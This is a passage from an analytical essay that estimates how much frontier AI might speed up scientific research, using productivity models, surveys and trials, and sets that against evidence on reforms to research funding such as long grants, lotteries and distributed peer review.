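| Field | Today's abilities, full adoption | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
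|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | about 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | about 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

The figures are multiples of current research output. Chemistry gains less because physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time in the laboratory sciences, compared with about 4% in most fields. Art and anthropology involve little physical work, but their output would rise to only about 1.35 times its current level with today's AI abilities, because much of the work is interpretation, which is hard to score automatically and therefore hard to train a model to do.

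The economists present these results as scenarios, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the model leaves out the quality of the hypotheses and much of the cost of equipment and materials. The headline figure of 16 also depends heavily on prices. It is roughly $95 divided by $6, so halving the price of AI would raise the ceiling to about 32, even if the AI were no more capable.

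Still, the model has an advantage over Amodei's promise as a measure of research productivity, because it holds the budget fixed and counts the cost of AI. Its results are therefore close to research multipliers.

The model covers only the time researchers spend on research. According to Park, SciNet estimates that teaching, reviewing and other duties take up 63.4% of their working time, which leaves 36.6% for research. The median figure of 38% of research hours is therefore about 14% of their total working hours. Moving ten percentage points of the working week from other duties to research would increase research time by about 27% without any AI, although universities would still need people to teach.

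### What has happened so far

Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech ran a comparable study in September. The study, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models (such as those that predict protein structures or the weather) and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

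In a 40-hour week, saving seven hours would let someone do about 1.2 times as much work. But according to Hall, 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it verifying what the AI produced. Subtracting a quarter leaves 5.25 hours saved, enough to do about 1.15 times as much work. Respondents also estimated their own time savings, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI.

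The survey also shows that later stages of research limit how much the saved time helps. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu suspects that many of these hypotheses are worth testing, but says the study didn't measure their quality. If they are good, more laboratory capacity could quickly produce discoveries, but if they are mediocre, the backlog would suggest only that ideas have become easier to generate.

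A randomised trial gives better evidence of cause and effect than any of these surveys. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff, Nathan Wilmers and colleagues recruited social scientists who hadn't adopted coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. They randomly chose 400 to receive two months of free access to Claude Code and followed everyone for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers.

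Six months is too short to expect many finished papers in social science, so the trial can't rule out a larger effect later. The control group could also use AI, which narrowed the difference between the groups. 42% of those given access used AI for data analysis, against 35% of the others. But participants started more projects without producing more papers, which is what one would see if the bottleneck had simply moved to a later stage. The researchers deserve some credit for reporting such a modest result about their employer's product.

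The trial also shows why comparisons between users and non-users can mislead. Researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents produced more than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work higher. But people who adopt new tools early may have been more productive anyway.

An earlier result seemed much more impressive, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, released by an MIT doctoral student in late 2024, described a materials laboratory with more than 1,000 scientists. Scientists with an AI tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the best of them nearly doubled their output. Prominent economists praised the work and newspapers reported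 it widely before MIT's announcement.

The paper's numbers were plausible and still are. It appealed to people because it offered a striking figure for something they badly wanted to know, from a real company, with what looked like random assignment. Few readers could check whether the laboratory had done any of this. Anyone using a figure for AI's effect on science should ask whether outsiders can examine the data and whether a second study agrees. This is also a reason not to rely too heavily on METR's partly redacted estimate.

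### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The gap between results in mathematics and results elsewhere is roughly what simple arithmetic predicts. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share p of the work s times faster. That share now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The project as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who used a similar argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

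| Share of work sped up (p) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.52 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.60 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.96 | 7.4 | 20 | 25 |

If p is 0.38, the median in Anthropic's report, research would go only 1.6 times as fast even if AI did its share instantly. If p is 0.52, the highest value for any field, the limit is 2.1 times. At these values of p, it hardly matters whether AI works at 10 or 100 times human speed, the range Amodei imagines. A stronger AI system helps mainly by doing work that current systems can't, which raises p.

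For a tenfold gain, AI has to do at least 90% of the work (p = 0.9), and 90% is enough only if AI does its share instantly. If AI is 20 times faster than people, it has to do about 95%. If it is 16 times cheaper, as in Anthropic's model, it has to do 96% to multiply output by ten on the same budget. In a laboratory science where 40% of the work is physical, automating all the rest gives at most a 2.5-fold gain.

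Yet Anthropic's most ambitious scenario gives three to four for those sciences, which is more than the formula allows. The model probably lets cheaper thinking replace some physical work, whereas the formula assumes that every project needs the same mixture of thinking and experiment however cheap thinking becomes. A more generous assumption, common in economics, is that researchers substitute one for the other as prices change, so that output rises by a factor of s to the power p. With 60% of the work automated at a sixteenth of the cost, the strict formula gives 2.3 and the generous one 5.3, with Anthropic's figure in between.

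The most important disagreement about AI in laboratory science is probably over how far thinking can replace experiments. A biologist with better hypotheses will waste fewer experiments, and an accurate simulation may make some unnecessary. Suppose AI did all the thinking instantly in a science where physical work takes 40% of the time. A tenfold gain would then require cutting the physical work to 10% of the original total. AI would have to reduce the number of experiments behind each discovery by three quarters, or robots would have to run them four times as fast.

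That claim isn't absurd, but it is much more specific than the promise of a tenfold speedup. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall in an interview that automation still covers a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and becomes much harder when animals are involved. Automated laboratories can also be very expensive.

The formula can also overestimate what AI adds, because Anthropic's figures count researchers' hours and Amodei's promise is about years. An experiment on mice might need only 100 hours of a scientist's attention but take six months. Automating those 100 hours would free the scientist but wouldn't make the mice age faster. A laboratory can run many experiments at once, so these waits don't limit the number of results, but they do slow research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.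 The waits are even longer in medicine.

### Weak links in the wider economy

Economists have applied the same reasoning to growth. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), a book chapter with the same title as the Google study, describes how Charles Jones has become more cautious. Jones, one of the economists who measured the fall in research productivity, explored in 2024 what would follow if AI raised economic growth to about 10% a year. His recent work emphasises weak links, the tasks that improve slowly and hold back everything that depends on them.

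Jones calculates that automating all cognitive work without limit would raise output by only 50%. Cognitive work accounts for about a third of the American economy, so p is one third and the formula gives 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) built a fuller model, in which automation spreads gradually and also speeds up the search for new ideas. Growth eventually accelerates in this model, but slowly. Output is 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. If growth would otherwise have been 2% a year, it would average about 2.2% over the first 20 years and 2.4% over all 40. The economy still needs tasks that people do, and because people improve slowly, those tasks limit how fast it can grow.

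These results give reason for caution about predictions of explosive growth, but they don't directly measure scientific progress. A cure for a common disease could benefit patients enormously and barely appear in economic output. The model's slow-improving tasks also come from the whole economy, including work unrelated to research. The result depends on people continuing to do those tasks, so good general-purpose robots would weaken it.

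The economist Daron Acemoglu is more pessimistic. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55% over ten years. But he left out AI's effects on science because he thought large scientific advances from AI were unlikely within a decade. Two years later, the mathematical results already make that omission look like a mistake, though their contribution to the economy is still unknown.

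Agrawal and colleagues need to revise their own estimate. In March, they split research into asking questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and assumed that human judgement would remain essential to some of these stages, especially where data are scarce. By December, AI had constructed a counterexample that mathematicians had sought for decades, which is hard to describe as filling gaps between known results. Their point about testing has held up better.

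### Could AI slow science down?

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor go further than the economists and argue that AI could slow science by adding to the glut of papers. They compare this to adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a tollbooth.

They also worry that AI could improve predictions without improving understanding. Astronomers once predicted the movements of the planets well by assuming that everything circled the Earth, and adding more circles whenever the predictions went wrong. AI could have helped them keep adding circles instead of correcting that assumption. Carelessness is a more immediate danger. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected evidence that a basic error in machine learning affected hundreds of papers across about 30 fields. The error occurs when information about the answers leaks into the data used to train a model.

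The autumn's proofs are clearly progress, and checking software makes errors in them unlikely. They suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where a machine can verify the result. The argument still seems strong where checking is slow, and the survey of scientists with growing backlogs fits it well. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building AI tools that find errors, which would speed up checking instead of adding to the backlog.

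A related worry is that AI draws scientists towards the same subjects. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans examined about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But work that used AI covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics, and scientists who built on it engaged with each other's work 22% less. This is probably because AI works best on questions with plenty of data, which tend to be ones that many people have already studied.

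The gain in papers is doubtful because more productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, a problem Anthropic's trial illustrates. The narrowing is harder to explain this way, but it is fairly small, and most of the papers came before AI agents could do much research. Newer systems may need less data, but they may also narrow research further in another way. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often ask AI to propose what to investigate. If thousands of them ask the same few models, many will probably get similar suggestions.

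Scientists report mixed effects. Most of those in the Google survey said that AI had given them more access to insights from other disciplines and broadened research in their field. About half also said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work, according to Gamble. The physicist Matthew Schwartz also describes mixed results in *Claude-shaped science* (2026). Claude found uses in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields for a calculation toolkit he had built with it. The connections were often correct but uninteresting until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

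Finally, sceptics point to the history of computers, which is better evidence that AI's gains will be delayed than that they will never come. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* argues that AI in science is repeating the pattern. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, once companies had reorganised their work around computers. Scientists may adapt to AI faster than those companies adapted to computers. In Anthropic's survey of quantitative social scientists, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

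### How much of the gain needs frontier AI?

The claim compares reform with frontier AI, so the gains from existing AI should be counted on both sides of the comparison. Anthropic's first scenario, which assumes today's abilities and full adoption, is a rough estimate of the gain that would still be available if work on stronger systems slowed. That gain is a factor of about 2 in computing and 1.4 in chemistry. Much of it is still to come, since most scientists don't yet use AI to the full.

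Frontier AI would add the difference between that scenario and the most ambitious one. In computer science, the estimate rises from 1.96 to between 15 and 16, a further factor of about eight. In chemistry, it rises from 1.41 to between three and four, a further factor of only two to three, even with an AI system able to do every part of the job that doesn't require hands. The gain would probably be similar in much of biology.

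The distinction between the two kinds of AI is sometimes unclear. The model that solved the invariant subspace problem was unreleased, so it counted as frontier AI in December 2026 by the definition used here, though the public may be using something equally capable within months. The further factor of two to three could also be too low if frontier AI learns to choose much better experiments or designs cheap robots to run them. The scenario includes neither possibility, and the case for a tenfold gain in laboratory science depends on at least one of them.

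## Reading the experiments on how science is funded

In laboratory science, then, reform may only have to match a further two- to threefold gain from frontier AI. Reformers have more evidence on funding than on most other things they want to change. Economists have compared scientists who won funding with similar ones who didn't, and a few funders have run trials on their own procedures. But nearly all of this work measures papers, citations or weeks saved, which are hard to convert into a research multiplier.

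### Paying people for longer

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the results.

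The best-known study of long, flexible funding, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), compared NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organisation. A typical NIH grant paid for a specified project and came up for renewal after about three years. Hughes usually appoints a person for five years, renews most appointments at least once, and lets scientists abandon projects that aren't working. The first review is lenient, and anyone who fails a review gets two more years of funding. Scientists have more reason to attempt something difficult if an early failure won't end their funding.

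The economists followed 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories. The economists gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of the Hughes scientists, then compared how output changed in the two groups. On their preferred estimate, a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most cited 1% by 97%. Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

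The 97% estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to about 215%, and a simpler before-and-after comparison of the same scientists gives 44%. The gap between the groups took four or five years to appear, so a trial that reported after two years would have found no difference.

Hughes also chooses scientists who are already very successful. Before their appointments, they had published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Weighting can correct for differences in people's records, but not for promise that the jury noticed and the records didn't show. The extra failures count against the idea that Hughes merely picked people who were about to succeed, though the jury could also have picked people who were about to take risks. Nintil calls the effect "huge, perhaps too good to be true". Both Nintil and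 Azoulay doubt that the model would work far beyond a narrow elite.

Hughes also gives its scientists generous budgets, and the economists acknowledge that these scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. A research multiplier measures progress for the same effort, so by number of papers this one is about 1. But the number of top papers rose more than the total. If papers per dollar stayed level, top papers per dollar rose by a factor of 1.97/1.39, or about 1.4. This estimate is rough, but it is a better guide than the 97% increase to what longer and freer funding might do.

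### How well reviewers choose

Most public funders ask other scientists to score grant applications, then fund the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. If reviewers choose badly and a better method exists, switching to it would cost little.

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether reviewers' scores predict results, using 137,215 standard NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Even after accounting for each applicant's field, past papers, past grants and university, they found that a grant whose score was one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) led to 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. Reviewers were evidently noticing something an applicant's CV didn't reveal.

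Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed Li and Agha's data and found that among the better-scoring grants, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in output. This is compatible with Li and Agha's result. The median grant received 116 citations and the mean was 291, because a few grants received far more than the rest. A small average advantage for better-scoring grants is worth having and shows up clearly over a hundred thousand grants, but it hardly helps a panel choose between two applications.

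Both analyses cover only funded grants, so neither can show what the rejected applicants would have achieved. Partial evidence comes from an American stimulus programme that briefly let the NIH's heart and lung institute fund 165 applications that its ranking would have rejected, alongside 458 that had met the usual standard. Wang (2026) recounts in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* that the two groups had statistically indistinguishable citation impact per million dollars. However, the extra grants were shorter and smaller, which may have made them look better on this measure, and the result doesn't rule out a moderate difference.

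Reviewers also disagree a good deal. Correlations between two reviewers' scores often fall between 0.2 and 0.4, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). Wang describes how researchers simulated redrawing the reviewers for 2,705 applications in an Australian competition. Only 9% of the applications won funding in every draw, and 59% of the actual winners lost in some draws.

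More reviewers would help with this. In UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025), a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 rises from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. The standard formula for averaging noisy scores predicts almost exactly that. If any two reviewers correlate at *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A reliability of 0.4 with three reviewers implies a correlation between individual reviewers (*r*) of about 0.18, which gives a reliability of 0.67 with nine. The improvement probably comes from averaging out reviewers' individual quirks. The larger panel may not pick better science, because nine reviewers can agree on the safe choice. Coe points out in *Metascience comes of age* that nine reviewers are also very hard to find.

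Some funders want to give more weight to a single reviewer's enthusiasm. A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer rescue an application that the rest of the panel would reject, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of it. Wang tested the reasoning behind it on 10,625 papers that a leading computer science conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. He compared ways of choosing extra papers to accept each year, equal to 10% of those already accepted. The papers with the next-best average scores had a mean citation rank 7.75 percentile points higher than papers with one unusually keen supporter, which did about as well as papers chosen by lottery.

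The result may not apply to grant applications, because they are plans, unlike conference papers, and a lone enthusiast may know more about a plan than about finished work. Wang also couldn't trace later citations for about 30% of the rejected papers. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that panels routinely reject brilliant ideas that have one champion.

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, estimate that ideally redistributing existing resources among American academics would raise scientific output by about 160%. They surveyed professors at roughly 150 institutions and asked how much salary they would give up for more research money or less administrative work. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research money. The economists used these answers to infer how productive each professor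 expected to be, and found that those at the 90th percentile of a field expected to be about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th.

These are beliefs about future output, drawn from hypothetical choices, and the economists describe the gains as plausible upper bounds. Their model also implies that about 40% more money, distributed as it is now, would produce the same 160% increase, which is a surprisingly strong response. Funders would also need to know who the most productive people are. Review scores explain so little of the variation in results that most of the 160% is out of reach without a much better way to identify them.

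### Lotteries

The case for partial lotteries is that reviewers can reject weak applications but can't reliably rank good ones. Drawing lots among the good ones may save panels from long arguments over near-identical applications, and it gives an unfashionable idea the same chance as a familiar one. It is less likely to raise average quality, since it replaces a noisy choice with a random one.

The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany ran the most informative comparison, in a programme of grants of up to €120,000 for risky ideas. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes the procedure, which began in 2017. In each round, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 applications from a shortlist of 80 to 120. The foundation then put all the eligible applications, including the jury's favourites, into a drum and drew the same number at random. In both groups, 60% of the projects led to publications,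 and the groups did not differ in the number of patent applications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that later funding and careers were also very similar.

The share of projects that published anything is a crude measure, and the groups were small. If each group had 70 projects, the true shares could differ by about 16 percentage points in either direction even if the observed shares were identical. Still, the trial suggests that the draw did no great harm. Women won about a quarter of the grants after the draw began, up from a sixth, though Knoke attributes this to the draw favouring younger researchers, more of whom are women.

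New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013, which gave researchers a randomised trial of funding itself. They compared winners with losers from the same draw, following 88 people for an average of 3.8 years. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, reports that winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. But the interval for papers runs from 0.67 to 1.39, so winning a grant might have cut output by a third or raised it by 39%. HERC calls the results inconclusive. The draw decided only three to eleven grants a year in its early years, according to the Volkswagen Foundation, so a precise answer was unlikely.

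The New Zealand trial can't show whether a lottery works better than a panel, because everyone in it had entered the lottery. It is useful as a check on studies that don't randomise. One such study, of New Zealand's Marsden Fund, found that winners published more and were cited more, according to Te Pūnaha Matatini, a research centre there. The trial's interval is wide enough to include such a gain, so the two results don't conflict, but only the lottery ensures that winners and losers were alike, on average, to begin with.

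Comparisons of people just above and just below a funding line can also mislead. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes a study in which applicants who narrowly missed out had more impact when they applied again than those who had narrowly won. This probably reflects who reapplied rather than any benefit from rejection. People whose research had gone well were more likely to reapply, so the study missed many of the less successful rejected applicants.

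The Swiss National Science Foundation tried drawing lots in one fellowship scheme between 2018 and 2020, then adopted the method in all its schemes as a last resort for ties, according to Research Professional News. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical ranking that shows where scores are too uncertain to separate applications, so that the draw covers only those. When the foundation simulated the approach on 181 fellowship applications, only two of the five panels needed a draw, so the reform affects too few decisions to change total output much.

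Drawing lots among all applications above a quality threshold affects far more decisions. However, it can fund one application and reject another that was clearly better, as *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes. The British Academy uses this kind of draw for grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. About 60% of applications have passed its threshold.

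The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications have risen by about 70% since the draw began in 2022, and that more awards have gone to researchers of Asian heritage and to universities that the academy had rarely supported. The academy doesn't yet know what the research produced. The extra applications also take up academics' time. In the 2025–26 round, over 1,200 applicants competed for 244 awards worth £2.2 million, the academy reports, compared with about 600 applicants a round before the draw. If each of the additional 600 spent three days applying, they used about eight working years in total.

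The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on public research funding, ran its own simulations and trials and concluded that the evidence was "insufficient to suggest" that partial lotteries are highly impactful or effective. That seems right for research output. The case for lotteries is stronger on fairness, which the research multiplier doesn't measure.

### Applicants as reviewers, and faster decisions

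In distributed peer review, every applicant must score some of the other applications, which solves the problem of finding reviewers. The Volkswagen Foundation tried it on 140 proposals while a conventional panel judged the same ones. The applicants recommended ten proposals and the panel recommended eleven, with three in common, and the foundation funded all eighteen (Research on Research Institute [RoRI], 2025).

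Two random selections would share about 0.8 proposals on average, so three is better than chance but not by much. The applicants and the panel agreed more on which proposals were respectable, as nine of the applicants' ten choices also reached the panel's shortlist of 70, where chance would give five. This fits the other evidence that reviewers can separate the better half of proposals from the rest but can't agree on the best few. Since the foundation funded both sets of winners, it could eventually compare what they achieve, though with so few projects only a very large difference would show.

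Distributed review saved the funder time, taking six weeks compared with 13 or 14 for the panel, but it required more work from scientists. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 12.3 hours of reviewing per proposal, compared with 45 minutes to four hours under the panel. Over 140 proposals, that comes to roughly 1,700 hours, compared with at most 560. Some of the extra reviewing was useful, because applicants valued the additional feedback.

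A trial by the UK Metascience Unit made funding decisions 53–65% faster, saving about three months, and UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, began using the approach more widely in October 2026. These figures imply that the process shrank from about five months to two. For a three-year project that can't start without the grant, that cuts the total time from 41 months to 38, or about 7%. Most scientists have other work to do while they wait, so the real gain is smaller.

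In April 2020, Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched Fast Grants to fund research on COVID-19, with a short application form and a promise to decide within 48 hours. The programme awarded more than $50 million, some of it for a cheap saliva test developed at Yale. When the organisers surveyed recipients, 64% said that the work wouldn't have happened without the grant.

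That survey had no comparison group, and people who have received quick money from a friendly funder tend to speak well of it. Speed also matters more in a pandemic than in most of science, because a result that arrives six months late may be useless. The more revealing finding was that 78% of recipients said they would change their research "a lot" if they had permanent funding to spend as they liked. This supports the Hughes result, although it is again evidence only of what scientists say they would do.

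Better evidence on several of these methods may come soon. In April, Stafford (2026), who helps run RoRI's experiments with funders, described work on distributed review, partial lotteries and rejection by staff before review. The funders' trials have so far measured speed, agreement and satisfaction far more often than discoveries, which take longer than most trials last.

### Managers, prizes and small firms

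Agencies modelled on America's defence research agency, DARPA, replace the review panel with a programme manager who sets a technical goal, picks teams and can stop paying them. Reformers often cite DARPA's early work on computer networks, which led to the internet. But DARPA has run hundreds of programmes since 1958 and people mostly remember the successes, so this example doesn't show how often the model works.

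ARPA-E, which applies the model to energy, has left better records. Its managers prefer proposals that reviewers disagree about or describe as creative. According to Wang, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that this preference did not significantly reduce projects' short-term performance, but that does not show that it helped. Goldstein and other colleagues also compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and with similar clean-energy companies. The funded firms patented more than any comparison group. In business they did better than the rejected applicants but no better than the similar companies, so whether the programme looks like a commercial success depends on the comparison group.

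Prizes pay for results and let entrants choose the method. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of contests for new farm machinery, held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839. Prizes attracted more entrants and more patents in the chosen areas, and medals seemed to matter more than money, which is encouraging for sponsors with small budgets. But inventors who moved into prize categories may have left other problems unsolved. A prize also needs a goal that the sponsor can describe in advance, which rules out much of basic science.

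One of the cleanest studies is the economist Sabrina Howell's 2017 paper on US Department of Energy grants to small companies. She used the department's confidential rankings of applicants to compare firms just above the funding line with firms just below it, which should be nearly identical. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later winning venture capital from about 10% to 19%, and also increased its patents and revenue. Much larger follow-on grants did little to attract more venture capital. This suggests that a funder could gain by making more small awards and fewer large ones.

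But this evidence is about companies, and raising venture capital doesn't show that a firm has discovered anything. If investors have a fixed amount to spend, a firm that won a grant may also have raised money that would otherwise have gone to a rival. Howell found signs that the grants paid for prototypes, which is evidence against a pure transfer but doesn't show how much the industry as a whole gained.

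Managers, prizes and targeted grants all depend on persuading scientists to work on something different. In 2020, Kyle Myers measured how hard this is by looking at which NIH scientists applied when the agency offered money for specified topics. It took a lot of money to move a scientist even slightly from their usual subject. Scientists have trained staff, equipment and reputations in one area, and these lose value when they leave it. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the cost of moving them. Any estimate of the effort needed to change what scientists work on should therefore include the switching cost, especially in the first few years.

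### New institutions

Some reformers would rather build new organisations than persuade existing funders to change. The non-profit Convergent Research has launched around ten focused research organisations since 2021. One of them, E11 Bio, is working on maps of the brain. In 2025 it described a method that labels neurons with combinations of proteins so that software makes fewer mistakes when tracing them. Another maintains Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

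Lean has become important partly because AI companies use it to verify proofs that their models write, so here reform and AI have made each other more valuable. It is hard to say how much credit the reform deserves, because Lean began at Microsoft about ten years before the focused research organisation took it over, and nobody knows how far it would have got otherwise.

The Arc Institute in California opened in 2021 with $650 million. It gives its lead scientists eight years of renewable funding, so they don't have to write grant applications, and its laboratories share specialist technical teams. Its researchers have discovered a new way of rearranging DNA and built the Evo models, which learn patterns from genomes. In 2025 a team used Evo to design complete viruses that infected bacteria.

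This is an impressive record for a young institute, but Arc, like Hughes, recruited people who were already outstanding and gave them a lot of money. Its best-known results also depend heavily on AI, so crediting them to both reform and AI would count them twice. A useful comparison would be with the later work of scientists Arc nearly hired.

Britain's ARIA started work in 2023, and its first programmes began funding teams the following year. By 2026 its projects ranged from cheaper computing hardware to brain implants, and they had produced early results but nothing that had changed a field. Hughes scientists took four or five years to pull ahead even though they already had working laboratories, so it would be unfair to expect more from ARIA's teams this soon.

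None of these institutions yet gives evidence of a general gain. They have no comparison groups, they chose their people carefully, and their supporters tend to talk about what worked. They could still be the most valuable reforms, because a tool that thousands of laboratories use can raise the productivity of people the institution never funds.

### From a funded group to a whole system

The Hughes result is the largest well-documented gain, so it is a good one to scale up to a whole country. Suppose a country has 10,000 laboratories with equal budgets, and the best 100, which already produce 5% of its important results, are given long, flexible funding. Their output of important results rises by 97% and their budgets rise by 40%, which is roughly the smallest budget increase that the Hughes figures imply if papers per dollar didn't rise. The extra money comes from the other laboratories,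 whose output falls in proportion to their budgets.

If *s* is the funded group's share of important results, *g* its gain and *c* the cut to everyone else, then

system gain = s × g − (1 − s) × c

The 100 laboratories raise the system's total by 0.05 × 97%, or 4.9%. Their extra money equals 40 ordinary budgets, and taking it from the other 9,900 laboratories lowers the total by 0.4%. The headline gain of 97% is therefore a net gain of 4.5% for the whole system.

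A reformer would then propose expanding the scheme to 1,000 laboratories, which might produce 30% of important results. The table shows what could happen. Its shares and reduced gains are invented for illustration.

| Scheme | Gain for the funded group | Gain for the system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 laboratories | 97% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 laboratories, effect holds | 97% | 26% |
| 1,000 laboratories, effect shrinks | 30% | 6% |
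| The same, with a third of the gain taken from other laboratories | 30% | 3% |

The effect would probably shrink, because the next 900 laboratories are less exceptional and the elite reviewers who give Hughes scientists detailed advice have limited time. The last row allows for talented researchers moving to Hughes laboratories. The 73 Hughes scientists trained 83 people who went on to win early-career prizes, while the 393 in the comparison group trained 90. Promising young researchers may well have chosen Hughes laboratories, and many would have done good work elsewhere.

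Citation rankings hide this problem. The top 1% of papers always contains 1% of papers, so when one group publishes more of them, another must publish fewer. If longer grants made every scientist twice as good, the measure wouldn't change. It can show that Hughes scientists overtook their rivals, but not that science advanced faster. Popular subjects and famous names also raise citation counts. Azoulay and colleagues cite evidence that the prestige of a Hughes appointment adds very little to citations, which eases the concern about fame but doesn't solve the ranking problem.

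### A range for funding reform

By this calculation, extending long and flexible funding to a tenth of laboratories would add between 3% and 26%. Changing how funders select projects could add more. By Li and Agha's figures, citations would rise by about 8% if reform made the average funded grant as good as one that now scores half a standard deviation better. The trials of lotteries and distributed review give no reason to expect that much, so the low estimate for the gain from selection is zero.

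Less paperwork would also help. Administrative work takes up 44% of American project leaders' research time, and cutting it by a quarter would give them about 20% more time for research. But students and junior researchers do much of the work. If the leaders supply a third of a laboratory's hours, the laboratory's total research time would rise by less than 7%. Cutting the leaders' administrative work by only a twentieth would raise it by about 1%.

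Multiplying the low figures together gives 1.04, and multiplying the high ones gives 1.46. A defensible range for the research multiplier from funding reform is about 1.05 to 1.5. A reasonable single guess is 1.15, near the low end, because reaching the top would require every reform to work well and none to overlap. The factor of 2.6 from Bertolotti and colleagues is better treated as a ceiling, since it would require funders to know everyone's productivity in advance.

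The evidence for this range is weak. Its upper end depends mostly on one study of 73 elite American biologists appointed in the 1990s, and on a guess about how far the effect would spread. Nobody has randomly assigned long and short grants to enough scientists, for enough years, to replace that guess with a measurement. The range also leaves out new institutions, for which no multiplier exists, and uses citations as a proxy for progress. If a handful of discoveries like Capecchi's account for most of a field's progress, a funding system that produced one more of them each decade could have a multiplier far above 1.5, and none of these studies would be large enough to detect it.

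## Checking whether changes to research practice worked

Reforms to research practice have a longer record than reforms to funding. American heart researchers began registering their trials in a public database around 2000, and psychologists adopted similar practices after the replication crisis. There is good evidence that some of these reforms reduce false findings. A comparison with AI requires evidence that they speed up discovery, and there is much less of that.

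Most of the reforms try to stop researchers from deciding what to report after they have seen the results. Suppose a trial tests a useless drug and measures ten unrelated outcomes. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. The probability that at least one of the ten outcomes will be significant by chance is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the researchers have to name their main outcome publicly before the trial, the chance of a false positive on that outcome is 5%.

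Researchers preregister a study by posting a dated plan, with their hypotheses and statistical tests, before they look at the data. But a journal can still reject a preregistered study because the result is dull. Registered reports prevent this because the journal accepts the study based on its question and method, before the results are known.

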